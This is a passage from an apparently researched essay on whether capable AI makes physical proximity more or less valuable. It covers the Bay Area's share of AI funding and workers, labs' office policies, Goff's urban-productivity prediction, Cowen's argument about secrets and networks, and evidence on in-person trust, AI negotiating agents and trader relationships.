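People who build AI and people who use it may choose differently where to work. In Glaeser and Ponzetto's model of Detroit and New York, cheaper communication drew inventors together and let factories leave. Similarly, AI could let accountants and support agents spread out while the engineers who make it crowd into a few neighbourhoods.

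### How close together the builders are

*San Francisco's AI Rebound Is Real, and So Is the Concentration Risk* (Kaufman, 2026) reports that Anthropic had 160 people in a 17,000-square-foot building in San Francisco in 2023. It now has nearly a million square feet in the city's Financial District. Its total staff grew from 940 at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 in late September 2026.

Most of the industry's money is also in the Bay Area. Garbarino (2026), in *San Francisco has $2 trillion in AI wealth*, cites The Economist's figures that OpenAI and Anthropic are together worth $2 trillion and that 91 other AI "unicorns" (private companies worth at least $1 billion) in the region are worth another $600 billion. The investor Elad Gil (2026), in *Unicorn Market Cap 2026*, calculates that the Bay Area has about 91% of the value of the world's generative-AI unicorns. *The AI Weekly* (2026), a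 newsletter from the bank MUFG, cites a review by the consultancy BCG in which Bay Area companies get over 70% of North American venture funding for AI.

Quartz (2026) reports that the Bay Area's share of American venture investment rose from 55% in 2025 to more than 80% in the first quarter of 2026. But a single $122 billion investment in OpenAI made up 45% of the national total that quarter. Without it, the Bay Area's share would have been about 64%.

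AI workers are much more spread out. *Bay Area's AI Job Growth Offsets Broader Tech Pullback* (2026), from the property company CBRE, counts 98,699 in the Bay Area, out of 751,000 in the United States and Canada. New York has nearly 68,000. Brookings' *Mapping the AI economy* (2025) reports that 13% of American AI job postings are in the Bay Area. PitchBook's *AI, Megadeals, and the Making of a Concentrated Venture Market* (2025) reports that the region has 22% of American venture deals of every kind and size.

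| What is counted | Bay Area's share |
|---|---|
| Value of generative-AI unicorns worldwide (Gil) | 91% |
| North American venture funding for AI (MUFG) | over 70% |
| Number of US venture deals, January to September 2025 (PitchBook) | 22% |
| AI workers in the US and Canada, June 2026 (CBRE) | 13% |
| US job postings for AI work (Brookings) | 13% |

The Bay Area's share of AI workers has probably been falling. CBRE reports that the number of AI workers in the two countries grew by 45% in a year. The Bay Area would have had to add about 31,000 to keep its share, but CBRE says it added "more than 20,000". If the true figure is close to 20,000, its share fell from about 15% to 13%.

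Some of the growth may also come from companies changing what they call themselves. For the first quarter of 2026, CBRE's *San Francisco Office Figures* (2026) attributes 58% of the office space leased in the city to AI-related companies, while CoStar's *AI firms account for most new office leases* (2026) puts their share of new leases at 45%, rising above 50% in the second quarter. Andrew Kimball, who runs New York City's economic development corporation, said in a Reuters story by Davies that the percentage of companies calling themselves AI companies is "just going up, up, up". Meanwhile the Bay Area's technology workforce has shrunk by 6% since 2022. California as a whole has lost 107,900 technology jobs since August 2022, according to Fox (2026), in *Is California a Harbinger of the AI Job Disruption?*

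### What the labs' office rules show

AI companies want their staff in the office, but how often varies. OpenAI's job advertisement *Research Program Manager* asks for three days a week in San Francisco and offers help with moving there. In its advertisement *Internal Communications Manager, Policy*, Anthropic asks all staff to be in an office at least 25% of the time and says some roles need more. Most of its staff are in the Bay Area, and some who live further away come in for one week a month, according to its careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*. Entrepreneur's *Microsoft's AI CEO Has a Strict In-Person Work Policy* reports that Microsoft planned to require three days a week. Kimball says that AI companies in New York are in "seven days a week", but his job is to attract companies to the city.

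These companies use the best AI before anyone else. If it made working side by side pointless, they should be among the first to notice, so their office rules are decent evidence that it hasn't done so yet for the people who develop it. The rules are much weaker evidence of how much time together the work needs, because they vary between companies. Someone who comes to Anthropic one week in four is in the office for fewer than half as many days as someone who comes to OpenAI three days a week.

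Anthropic interviews all its applicants by video call, although Google and other big employers have brought back in-person interviews because of cheating. So Anthropic seems to want its employees to work in the same building, but is willing to assess applicants remotely.

An attendance rule also reflects the boss's preferences, which may have little to do with output. The Straits Times' *The secret reason bosses want everyone back in the office* (2026), by Adam Grant, Marissa Shandell and Courtney Elliott, reports that a third of American companies now require full-time office attendance. The three call this a power and status move, and say the evidence is clear that it doesn't raise productivity. The productivity claim is fair for experienced staff like those at Trip.com, but less so for the junior engineers at the online retailer, who learned more when their team sat together.

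Office leases don't show that companies value proximity highly either, because space is cheap next to salaries. San Francisco's average asking rent in early 2026 was about $71 per square foot a year. At 150 square feet per person, that is about $10,700 a year, less than 5% of $239,000, the lowest salary in OpenAI's advertisement. A company can justify that rent if it believes the office makes people a few percent more productive. Staff pay more to be there. By Goff's calculation, the median Bay Area house costs $1.45 million, more than ten times the median household income.

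### Other reasons for the cluster

The people who know the most about AI live close together, but new industries usually cluster at first, so this is less informative about AI itself. Brookings' *New data shows that without intervention generative AI jobs will continue to cluster in the same big tech hubs* notes that digital industries tend to start in a few hubs and spread gradually. It also cites work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and his team, who found that most disruptive technologies of the past 20 years have stayed highly concentrated in the places that pioneered them. That lasting concentration is some evidence that proximity, or something that goes with it, keeps its value long after an industry stops being new.

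Investors were already in the Bay Area too. According to PitchBook, the region received half of the money committed to American venture funds over the past decade. *The geography of AI firms* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, maps 1,246 AI firms in 32 economies and finds that venture capital flows to places with many of them. This could be because investors follow the firms or because firms start where funding is available.

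Many of the engineers were also in San Francisco, where they can change employers more easily. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed people in AI jobs as they moved between firms in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia. In 2022 the top tenth of firms that hired such people got 73% of them, up from 56% in 2010. The paper treats these moves as a way for tacit knowledge to travel. It measured firms, not places, but a city full of AI firms makes moving easy, since an engineer who leaves one lab for another can keep her house and her children's school. San Francisco would then be valuable to her and to both labs even if people from different companies never talked about work.

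Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, counted about 75 AI events in the city in September 2023 and found that many AI engineers had only just arrived. Hundreds of start-ups from Europe and Asia attended one convention, where many paid at least $20,000 for a booth so they could talk to investors. A founder who lived in San Francisco could meet an investor by sitting next to one at a party. People who move there to meet investors are paying for in-person contact that brings them money and introductions, rather than teaching them how to build better AI.

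The Bay Area already led the software industry before capable AI existed, so its lead in AI shows that being near others in the industry is still valuable, but not that AI has made it more valuable. AI firms clustering more tightly than software firms did at the same age would be evidence of an increase, for example.

### Why everyone else might spread out

Goff thinks AI will make cities less important for the people who use it. His argument rests on knowledge spillovers, which the economist Alfred Marshall described in 1890 as a central reason people in the same trade gather in one place. Since AI can supply knowledge without another person, a young accountant in a small town could learn from it much of what she would otherwise have to move to a big city for.

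Goff doesn't expect cities to empty. He accepts Lin, Frey and Wu's finding that distant teams produce fewer breakthroughs, and he suspects that cities will keep benefiting research, because research combines ideas in new ways instead of passing on existing ones. But researchers are a small part of the workforce even in San Francisco. Goff doesn't consider a future in which AI can do every job.

So far, people in the region where AI is built also use it the most. In a survey reported in *The Bay Area Stands Alone on AI* (Klaus and Baldassare, 2025), working residents of the Bay Area were more likely than Californians in general to use AI daily at work and to say it had made them more productive. This is weak evidence against Goff, because email also caught on first in the largest cities, while the industries that used it most were moving jobs out of them. AI use has already spread further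 than AI development. Brookings lists 79 American metropolitan areas that mostly lag in AI talent and research but have notable business adoption of AI.

### What Goff predicts

People in larger cities tend to produce and earn more. Researchers describe this with a formula in which output per person is proportional to

N^β

where *N* is the city's population and β, the exponent, says how fast output per person rises with size. If β were zero, size would make no difference. Most estimates put it between 0.05 and 0.10, so doubling a city's population goes with 3.5% to 7% more output per person. One theoretical model gives 1/6, or about 12% for each doubling.

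Goff predicts that by 2035 the exponent will be at least one percentage point lower than in 2025, for example 0.07 instead of 0.08. If a city of 500,000 people produces $70,000 per person, a city with eight times the population produces about $82,700 per person with an exponent of 0.08, and about $81,000 with 0.07. The lower exponent would therefore reduce the larger city's output by about $1,700 per person a year, or 2%, and shrink its lead over the smaller city by about an eighth.

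The prediction could fail even if Goff is right about AI users. The exponent covers everyone in a city, and most of the value of the companies that build AI is in the Bay Area, one of the country's largest urban areas. If those companies grow quickly enough, they could raise output per person there and hide a decline in what accountants gain by working in the area. The prediction could also come true for reasons unrelated to AI, as Goff admits. Estimates of β depend heavily on where researchers draw a city's boundary, so he asks for the same method in both years.

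### Whether the advantage was already shrinking

Goff argues that AI would only speed up a decline already in progress. That claim depends on how the *urban wage premium*, the extra pay that people earn in cities, has changed over time, and economists disagree about this.

Boustan, Bunten and Hearey (2013), whom Goff cites, put the American urban wage premium at 35% in 1940, between 20% and 25% in 1980, and above 35% again by 2010. Butts, Jaworski and Kitchens (2023) estimate that it fell from 16.2% in 1950 to about 5% in 2010. The estimates differ because Butts and colleagues tried to remove the effect of *sorting*, and Boustan and colleagues did not. Suppose a lawyer who would earn $150,000 anywhere moves from a small town to Chicago. Average pay rises in Chicago and falls in the town, but the city hasn't made her more productive.

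House prices may have increased sorting. Goff cites Ganong and Shoag (2017), who argue that expensive housing keeps low-paid workers out of high-income cities. The workers who stay are then mostly well paid, so the measured big-city premium grows even if cities have become no better at making people productive. The premium also differs by education, and for workers without a college degree it fell by two-thirds between 1990 and 2015, according to the economist David Autor.

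If the corrected figures are right, the premium was falling by nearly two points a decade long before ChatGPT. The premium compares cities with the countryside, so it isn't the same measure as Goff's exponent, but the earlier decline makes it harder to attribute a further fall to AI.

More recent work creates a different problem for Goff. In *There's Nothing in the Air*, Adenbaum, Babalievsky and Jungerman (2025) used French administrative data to study why wages grow faster in bigger cities. Accounting for workers' firms and coworkers removed about 80% of the difference in wage growth. Workers in big cities also changed jobs more often. Among people who stayed in the same job, the same adjustment removed 94% of the difference, and what remained could be chance.

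Goff supports his view with evidence that cities matter less than economists thought, but if people learn little from the city around them, AI has little to replace. Suppose the exponent is 0.08 and knowledge spillovers between firms account for a tenth of it. If AI eliminated all of these spillovers, the exponent would fall by only 0.008, and Goff would narrowly lose. He could still win, because the French result is consistent with people learning a lot from their own coworkers, and AI might replace some of that learning too. The French result also may not hold everywhere, since Atkin and colleagues found signs that knowledge passes between firms in Silicon Valley when their staff run into each other.

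### Beijing after ChatGPT

The most detailed evidence on AI and location comes from a single city. *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses 4,995,615 job postings from 2018 to 2024, matched to 1,383 neighbourhoods. Five AI models rated 1,605 occupations by *exposure*, meaning how far AI could do or help with the work. A neighbourhood scores high if employers there advertise many highly exposed jobs, such as algorithm engineer or financial analyst.

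Beijing's AI-exposed jobs remained clustered in the technology district of Zhongguancun, Financial Street and the central business district, and this clustering seems to have become stronger after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The only notable spread was to the city's new administrative centre outside the core.

However, neighbourhoods with exposure one standard deviation higher in 2018 had advertised wages about 14% lower in 2023 and 2024 than they would otherwise have had. The study used 2018 exposure so that later changes in hiring couldn't affect the comparison. The estimated drop was 17.5% in 2023. The 2024 estimate was smaller and could be due to chance. Highly educated people kept arriving in these neighbourhoods, and the study calls this combination of lower wages and continued arrivals a "high-skill trap".

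AI may not have caused the drop in wages. Wages in the most exposed neighbourhoods peaked in 2021, a year before ChatGPT, when the Chinese government was tightening its rules on technology companies. The estimate barely changes after adjusting for the tighter rules, the pandemic and the property slump. But the neighbourhoods with many technology companies are largely the ones with many exposed jobs, so it is hard to separate the effect of the rules from the effect of AI. OpenAI also didn't offer ChatGPT in China, so a drop of 17.5% within a year seems very fast for AI to have caused.

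According to the study, the jobs stayed because AI handles codified knowledge, while creative work still depends on tacit knowledge that people exchange face to face. That may be true, but the data don't measure tacit knowledge or meetings. A simpler explanation is that companies have leases and staff with homes nearby, and rarely move within two years of a new technology.

The wage result is also hard to reconcile with the study's claim that AI magnifies the returns to being in the core. If it did, pay there should rise relative to pay elsewhere, unless employers keep all of the gain. Falling pay in the core is closer to what Goff would expect, which is that the jobs stay but the advantage of working there shrinks. It doesn't confirm his prediction, though, because he compares large cities with small ones, while the Beijing study compares neighbourhoods within one very large city.

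### The test Goff proposes

Goff suggests a better test, which economists could run now with public data. Young workers gain more from big cities than older ones do. If AI is replacing what they used to learn there, the big-city premium for young workers should shrink most in the industries that AI affects most.

For example, suppose that in 2022 young accountants earned 20% more in big cities than in small ones, and young dentists earned 15% more. By 2026 both premiums are 14%. The accountants' premium has fallen six points and the dentists' has fallen one, so the five-point difference is an estimate of how much AI reduced the value of being in a big city.

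To his knowledge nobody had done this, and no published study seems to have done it yet.

The result would depend partly on why young people earn more in big cities. Goff cites Peri (2002), who credits knowledge spillovers, and Wheeler (2006), who points to matching, meaning that a large city has more employers, so workers have a better chance of finding one that suits them. An AI that explains tax law replaces some of the spillovers but doesn't give a small town more employers. If Wheeler is right, the big-city wage premium could survive even if AI fully replaced the spillovers.

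Remote work also makes the big-city wage premium harder to interpret, because most of the jobs most exposed to AI can be done from home. A young accountant who works for a Chicago firm from a small town may earn nearly the Chicago wage, so remote work could shrink the premium even if AI had no effect. Hiring could bias the result the other way. If big-city firms respond to AI by hiring only the best few beginners, the average pay of those hired rises, and the premium looks strong even though most young people can no longer earn it. An economist could partly address these problems by following the same people over time and by looking separately at exposed jobs that still require someone on site, such as hospital records clerk.

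## Private information and deals among powerful people

People who run large companies, funds and governments meet to hear unpublished information, to judge whether they can rely on each other, and to make agreements that courts may never enforce. Tyler Cowen argues that AI makes these meetings more valuable. Other economists expect AI agents to find partners and negotiate for people, which would make many of these meetings unnecessary.

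### Cowen's argument

*Tyler Cowen* (Perell, 2025) is a podcast interview with Cowen about writing with AI. Cowen argues that AI gives everybody public knowledge almost free, so people who owed their position to knowing public things lose their advantage, and unpublished knowledge counts for more. People also have a reason to publish less, and Cowen expects "a world replete with secrets". They share secrets with people they trust, often expecting one in return. Being good at these exchanges and knowing the right people therefore become more valuable, and Cowen says he now travels and meets people much more.

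He also thinks a person's network could be worth fifty times what it was, for a reason that doesn't depend on secrets. The most capable people can get far more done with AI working for them, but they still need a human to invest in them, hire them or give them a grant.

| Claim | What supports it |
|---|---|
| AI makes public knowledge cheap | Experiments, including those with support agents |
| Unpublished knowledge gains value | Argument |
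| People trade it with those they trust | Argument, and most people's experience |
| Networks become far more valuable | Argument (the fifty-fold figure is a guess) |
| People have to travel to build networks | Data on investors, traders and scientists from before capable AI |

The claim about unpublished knowledge confuses the share of income that such knowledge provides with the amount it earns. Suppose a metals trader earns $100 a day by reading published reports better than her rivals do and another $100 from private tips. If AI lets everyone read the reports equally well, she loses the first $100. Tips then provide all of her income instead of half, but they still earn her $100 a day.

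Tips gain value in absolute terms only if AI helps a trader do more with them. When she hears that a smelter is about to close, an AI agent might work out within minutes which manufacturers will run short of metal, and she can trade on all of them. That seems likely to increase profits for whoever hears first. But her rivals' agents are just as quick, so the tip also loses its value sooner.

The argument about networks has a similar weakness. AI makes a founder more productive, so an investor's backing could achieve more. But it may also let her do the work of a team by herself, and then she would need less money and fewer people's approval.

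Networks don't always require travel. Cowen's list of ways to keep up with AI includes getting into good chat groups, which are hard to join but entirely online. The travel writer Gary Leff responds in View from the Wing's *AI Makes Travel More Important Than Ever* that people often form and maintain such relationships in person. He also thinks Cowen underestimates how many secrets AI will know, since Google already stores people's email and tracks their phones. But a company that holds private data doesn't normally let its AI share it with other customers, so the data gives the company an advantage and leaves gossip as scarce as before for everyone else.

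By May 2026 Cowen was emphasising personal qualities more than secrets. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age*, reports him saying that "charisma will matter more", that looks will too, and that the "egghead class" will lose status. He expects elite lawyers and consultants to be among the losers, and people who show initiative, including immigrants and workers in poorer countries, to be among the winners. This is in some tension with his view that networks are becoming more valuable, because elite lawyers and consultants already have them.

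Wong (2026), in *Why businesses are investing in human connection in the age of AI*, makes a similar case about trust and points to companies that are spending more on conferences and communities. Their spending shows what they expect to gain, though the actual gains may differ.

### Why leaders meet in person

A private conversation is easier to deny than an email. Suppose a chief executive wants to know whether the head of a rival company would consider a merger. If she writes to him and the message leaks, her company's share price moves and her best staff start looking for other jobs. If she raises it on a walk and he isn't interested, both can behave as if she never asked. Deniability also helps people hide agreements that regulators would forbid.

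AI could make remote conversations harder or easier to deny. Software that transcribes every call and searches years of messages makes them riskier, which favours talking in person. But AI can now fake a voice, so people may find it easier to dismiss a genuine recording as a forgery.

Leaders also meet to judge each other's intentions. Many scholars of international relations regard what leaders say in person as *cheap talk*, meaning talk that is no evidence of their intentions, because a leader who plans to break a promise has every reason to sound sincere. *The Force of Face-to-Face Diplomacy* (Holmes, 2013) contrasts this with diplomats' long-standing view that nothing replaces meeting a counterpart. Holmes's explanation, according to de Posch's (2018) review of his later book, is that the brain has a system that simulates the intentions of a person met face to face.

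The best-known counterexample is George W. Bush's 2001 meeting with Vladimir Putin, after which Bush called him "very straightforward and trustworthy". His adviser Condoleezza Rice later said that Bush had "naively trusted Putin", according to William & Mary, the American university where Holmes teaches. Holmes still agrees with the diplomats, saying in William & Mary's *facetime vs. face time diplomacy in the age of technology* that other channels can hardly replicate the understanding and trust that people get from meeting. *Social bonding in diplomacy* (Holmes and Wheeler, 2019) examines why some leaders form a bond when they meet and others don't.

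Diplomats' accounts are weak evidence of the value of meeting in person. De Posch notes that most sources on diplomacy are insiders' personal reflections, which are hard to generalise from. Diplomats are also unlikely to conclude that the meetings they spent their careers in were pointless. Leaders often meet only once their officials have nearly agreed, so the meeting itself may contribute little to the deal.

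A laboratory experiment avoids these problems, though its stakes were tiny. He, Offerman and van de Ven (2015), in *The Sources of the Communication Gap*, recruited 334 people in Amsterdam and paired them. Each person chose whether to cooperate. If both did, they earned 8 each, and if neither did, 4 each. If only one cooperated, that person got nothing and the other got 12. Refusing therefore paid 4 more, whatever the partner did.

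| What the pair did before choosing | Share who cooperated |
|---|---|
| Nothing (they met only afterwards) | 21% |
| Sat together in silence for ten seconds | Slightly more than 21% |
| Talked for two minutes, with promises forbidden | 43% |
| Talked for two minutes freely | 77% |

Seeing the other person's face made hardly any difference. Talking made a difference even when participants could not say what they intended to do, and they were somewhat able to predict who would cooperate. Most of those who made a promise kept it.

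The researchers attribute about 74% of the total increase to people recognising who was cooperative, and 26% to people feeling bound by their own promises. Allowing promises added 34 points, compared with 22 from talking about other things. The researchers credit part of the 34 points to recognition, because a promise also helps the partner judge whom to trust. They estimate that part from participants' stated expectations, so the split is less certain than the cooperation rates.

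For Bush and Putin, the result is more encouraging about promises than about reading faces. Participants had little to gain by lying and no training in it, while a president has much to gain and plenty of training. A president may also break a promise because his parliament or his successor refuses to honour it. The experiment compared meeting in person with having no contact at all, so it doesn't show how much a meeting adds to a phone call.

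The researchers suggest that an expensive trip also signals how much the visitor cares about the meeting, and they cite evidence that people find messages more credible when the sender has paid to send them.

### What investors and business travellers gain

Venture capitalists, who invest in start-ups, deal with the same founders for years, so they are a good test of what repeated meetings add. In *The Impact of Venture Capital Monitoring*, Bernstein, Giroud and Townsend studied 22,986 American start-ups and their lead investors between 1977 and 2006. About 40% of the start-ups were more than 500 miles from their lead investor. In 1,131 cases, a new airline route shortened the journey between an investor and a company it already backed. The new routes saved an average of 126 minutes per round trip, which can turn an overnight stay into a day trip.

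After a new route opened, the start-ups produced 3.1% more patents, and each patent received 5.8% more citations. The start-ups were also 1.4% more likely to go public or be sold for a substantial sum. The investors had already chosen these companies, so better selection can't explain these gains.

Airlines open routes to booming places, where start-ups might have done well anyway, so Bernstein and colleagues compared companies in the same city and year, only some of which had become easier for their own investor to reach. The gains came mainly from quicker journeys for lead investors, who do most of the supervising, and much less from quicker journeys for investors who mostly just provide money. This is good evidence that visits helped.

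It's less clear how much more often the investors travelled. In a survey of 306 investors, almost 90% agreed they would visit a company more often if there were a direct flight. The gains are also modest, and the data end before video calls became good. If better access to an investor raises a company's patents by 3%, a fifty-fold rise in the value of a network would have to come from something other than easier visits.

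In *Knowledge Diffusion in the Network of International Business Travel*, Coscia, Neffke and Hausmann used company card payments in 127 countries from 2011 to 2016 to look for the effects of visits on whole economies. Spending on business travel rose 47% in those five years, even as it became easier to work together online.

Industries grew faster in countries that received more visitors from places where those industries were already strong. A 10% increase in such visitors was associated with a 0.6% increase in the industry's growth. The cards don't record travellers' occupations, so the researchers estimated them from the mix of businesses in each traveller's home country. If half of Germany's businesses made cars, for instance, they would count half of German visitors as carmakers.

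Growth can attract visitors as well as result from them, so Coscia and colleagues also estimated the effect using differences in visa rules between countries, which make travel easier or harder. This estimate was, if anything, somewhat larger. But governments that get on well tend to relax visa rules and trade more with each other, so the test doesn't fully settle whether visits cause growth.

Coscia and colleagues think visits mostly help by making investment and trade possible. They can't say whether travellers bring know-how or learn whom to deal with, which they call know-who. AI is much more likely to replace the know-how. Know-who includes private information, such as which factory owner in Poznań pays his suppliers on time, and somebody has to deal with him to find that out.

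### What AI agents could do instead

The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that the cost of using markets shapes how people organise business. A buyer has to learn prices, negotiate, write a contract and check that the other side keeps to it. *The Coasean Singularity?*, by Shahidi, Rusak and three other economists, predicts that AI agents will do much of this very cheaply.

They argue that agents will change bargaining because an agent can keep negotiating long after a person would want to finish and do something else. An agent can bargain with many sellers at once, and could start negotiating in January 2026 for a holiday rental in summer 2027. It could also draw on millions of house sales, whereas most people buy a house about once a decade, from someone whose estate agent sells houses every day.

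Agents could also give leaders some of the deniability they get from a private walk. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of a job applicant who wants to ask about maternity leave but fears what the question would reveal. If both sides agree beforehand that their agents will ask every legally permitted question, asking reveals nothing. Anonymity can also protect a negotiator. Disney bought the land for Walt Disney World anonymously so that the sellers wouldn't raise their prices, and a chief executive's agent could sound out ten possible merger partners without naming her.

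These arguments are about what agents could do, and mostly concern consumers. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to move human effort towards judgment, oversight and relationships, which is close to Cowen's view. They also explain why some deals are hard to delegate. Someone selling a house mainly wants a high price and a quick sale. A buyer may care about schools, noise, light and many other things, and may not know how much each matters to her until she sees the house. A government negotiating a treaty is much more like the buyer than the seller.

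An AI mediator could help when both sides bluff. Suppose the owner of a company would sell for as little as $80 million and a buyer would pay up to $100 million. She asks for $120 million, he offers $60 million, and the talks fail even though both would have accepted $90 million. If each privately told an AI their real limit, it could propose $90 million.

But each of them would gain by lying to the mediator. If the owner says her limit is $95 million and the AI splits the difference, she gets $97.5 million. If the buyer also lies and says his limit is $85 million, the AI finds no deal. The two sides also have to trust whoever runs the AI. American and Chinese negotiators would be very unlikely to reveal their real limits to a model on a server that one of the two governments could search.

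AI advisers could replace contacts who explain how things are usually done. A first-time founder used to need a friend in the business to tell her whether an investor's terms were normal, but now an AI that has read thousands of contracts can tell her. Cowen's interview gives a similar example from physics, where the view in early 2025 was that calling the world's top three or four experts was still better than asking an AI. AI has since solved mathematical problems that experts had failed to solve, so expertise alone is a weaker reason to call. But the founder's friend may still know how this particular investor behaved when another company ran out of money. The friend also risks his reputation when he introduces her to an investor, which makes his recommendation worth more than an AI's.

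*Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) tested AI agents that negotiated with each other using instructions that people had written. Another AI model scored each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance. Agents with warmer instructions reached agreement more often. Agents with more dominant instructions got more for themselves when they reached a deal, but dominance had no significant effect on the other outcomes.

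Some traits of good human negotiators also work between AI agents, and anyone can give an agent those traits by typing a sentence. This is a problem for Cowen's prediction about charisma when agents negotiate, though a warm manner is still hard to fake for long in person.

*Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (November 2026) compares language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, with programs that follow fixed rules, search through possible deals or learn by practice. They competed in a market where goods were scarce, and the language models lost to the two strongest programs in the large majority of comparisons. A chatbot is therefore not the best bargainer available, but a company could give its AI agent one of the stronger programs as a tool.

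We can learn about bargaining from these contests, but little about what happens after a deal is signed. In the annual competition for negotiating software that began in 2010, the issues are fixed, and each side has a private formula that scores any agreement. A seller might get 70% of her points for price and 30% for speed of payment. Because the score is based on the agreed terms, it doesn't change if the buyer signs and then doesn't pay.

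### Holding a partner to the deal

The best evidence that finding a partner and relying on them are separate problems comes from shopkeepers and wholesalers in Lagos. For *The value of face-to-face* (2021), the economist Meredith Startz surveyed 620 Nigerian traders who imported goods such as clothes and electronics. Many flew to the countries they bought from, and they spent as much on travel as on shipping and customs combined. Experienced traders kept travelling, even to suppliers they already knew.

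She estimates that traders who order from home get goods 1.7 months behind the latest styles, because it's harder to see what is available. They also pay 15.5% more, because they have to pay first and need to give the supplier a reason not to keep the money.

A simplified version of her model explains the higher price. Suppose a supplier has received a price *p* for shoes that cost him *c*. If he ships them, he earns p − c now and the same again each time the trader returns, which she does with probability *r*. If he keeps the money and sends nothing, he earns *p* once. Shipping pays him at least as well when

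(p − c) / (1 − r) ≥ p

or, rearranged, when p is at least c/r. A 15.5% premium corresponds to a trader who comes back about 87% of the time.

An AI that is good at finding suppliers could make it more expensive to keep them honest. Suppose a trader buys boxes of shoes that cost her supplier $88 to make, and she returns to him 90% of the time. She has to pay about $98 a box to keep him honest. Then an AI agent finds her a supplier with costs of $81. But the agent keeps finding better offers, so she returns to any one supplier only 75% of the time. The new supplier has less future business to lose, so she has to pay him $108.

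Startz estimates that solving both the problem of finding goods and the problem of trust would make Nigerian consumers 14% better off in these goods. Solving only the first would make them 4.5% better off, and solving only the second 7%. The combined gain is larger than the sum of the separate gains, partly because traders travel to solve both problems at once. So even an AI that found every product perfectly would provide only about a third of the benefit.

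According to Startz, hiring an agent in China doesn't solve the problem, because the trader then has to trust the agent. An AI agent won't steal the money, but it can't physically inspect the goods in Guangzhou, so it has to rely on someone there or on a video that the supplier could fake.

Traders can solve the trust problem without flying, though. In *Relational Frictions Along the Supply Chain*, Wiles and Houeix (2024) ran an experiment with 1,862 small clothing firms in Senegal. They connected a random 80% of the firms to three suppliers in Turkey through WhatsApp groups. When mystery shoppers later asked for particular clothes, these firms were 25% more likely to have them, and what they sold was 32% more likely to be high quality.

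Some of the connected firms also got help deciding whether to trust the suppliers. One version was a group chat where firms could discuss the suppliers, starting with a recommendation based on real test orders. In another, the researchers told firms that any supplier with consistently bad ratings would lose access to 150 to 200 potential customers. All the connected firms ordered similar amounts at first. In the six months after the study, those that had received this help ordered nearly four times as much from the suppliers as those that had received only the introduction.

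The formula suggests why this works without anyone flying to Istanbul. If ten traders order at different times and all hear about any cheating, a supplier who cheats one of them loses all ten, and the 15.5% premium shrinks to less than 2%. AI could make such records cheaper to keep and harder to manipulate. However, the goods the mystery shoppers bought cost only $20 to $40, and the relationships were less than a year old.

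Online marketplaces already offer some protection, but firms still have to trust them. Most of the Senegalese firms had heard of sites such as Alibaba, but 85% had never bought anything on one. They found the sites complicated and didn't believe the information on them. People may have the same doubts about AI agents for a while.

Taken together, the evidence covers different parts of a deal:

| Part of the deal | Evidence that people can do without meeting | Evidence that meeting helps |
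|---|---|---|
| Finding a partner | Introductions in Senegal | Nigerian traders found newer goods by travelling |
| Agreeing terms | Contests between AI negotiators | Little direct evidence |
| Judging whether someone will cooperate | Ratings and shared recommendations in Senegal | The Amsterdam experiment, compared with no contact |
| Making it work over years | Repeat orders in Senegal, for less than a year | Start-ups with quicker flights to investors; Nigerian traders who keep travelling |

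Ratings work for clothes because buyers can talk about their purchases, but powerful people can't rate each other on agreements they want to keep secret. If two finance ministers privately agree to support each other's currencies and one breaks the agreement, the other can't complain publicly. He can only refuse to deal with that minister again, which won't deter someone who is about to leave office.

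A computer can enforce some promises, for example by holding a payment until a delivery arrives, but only if it can check whether they were kept. If a fund manager tells a friend that a company is in trouble and he passes it on, she may never find out who talked, and no system can take the secret back. So she has to decide beforehand whether he is discreet, probably based on how he has handled her earlier secrets.

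## Who gains influence over AI under each answer

If capable AI makes meeting in person more valuable, influence over AI should shift towards people who already spend time with those who run AI companies, funds and governments. Most people will never know a fund manager or a minister well enough to be told a secret. If AI replaces in-person coordination, influence would not necessarily spread, because whoever owns the AI would need fewer other people's cooperation and could more easily ignore them.

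### Being near the people who decide

Suppose two people think of the same safety test for new AI models. One lives in San Francisco and mentions it to a neighbour who works at an AI company, and the neighbour passes it on to the person who runs the company's tests. The other lives in Lagos and sends the company a carefully argued email. Such emails used to be rare enough to get some attention, but AI has made them easy to write, and the company now gets hundreds a week. A careful argument no longer makes her idea stand out, and she has no other way to show the company that it is good.

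The Bay Area has most of the AI industry's money but only about 13% of the AI workers in the United States and Canada, so this change would hurt most AI workers too. If Cowen is right that networks are becoming far more valuable, it would hurt them more.

Closeness is also a drawback for people whose job is to check on the companies. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties to a client would probably have to step aside. But it may be hard to find people who understand AI companies and have no friends there, because so many people with that knowledge live in the same place.

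### When headquarters can copy what local managers know

The other route to concentrated influence is through ownership rather than meetings. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig model it with a headquarters and two local managers, who might each run one café in a chain. They ask who should own the cafés, because the owner decides everything that the contract leaves out. A manager can put effort into learning what her neighbourhood likes to eat, and headquarters can put effort into the brand. Neither kind of effort can be written into a contract, so each side makes it only if it expects to gain.

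The three of them then split the profit by bargaining. The model uses a rule called the *Shapley value*, which gives each person the average of what they add when the three join the business one at a time, across all six possible orders. In three of those orders a manager joins before headquarters does, and she adds only what she can earn alone, since the managers can't run a joint business without headquarters. In one order she joins when only headquarters is there, and in two she joins last. So her effort earns her half of what it is worth when she works alone, plus a sixth of what it is worth when she works with headquarters, plus a third of what it is worth when all three work together. The last of these amounts is the same whoever owns the cafés, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

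Suppose an extra hour the manager spends learning the neighbourhood's tastes is worth $60 when she and headquarters run only her café. The result then depends on two numbers. The first, α, is the share of the $60 that she could earn without headquarters if she owned the café. The second, λ, is how many times as much her hour is worth when headquarters controls both cafés and can coordinate them, for example by buying ingredients together.

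If she owns her café, the hour earns her a sixth of $60 plus half of α × $60. If headquarters owns both cafés, it earns her a sixth of λ × $60 and nothing for working alone, because she has no café. She therefore has more reason to make the effort under central ownership when

λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2

or, multiplying by six, when λ > 1 + 3α.

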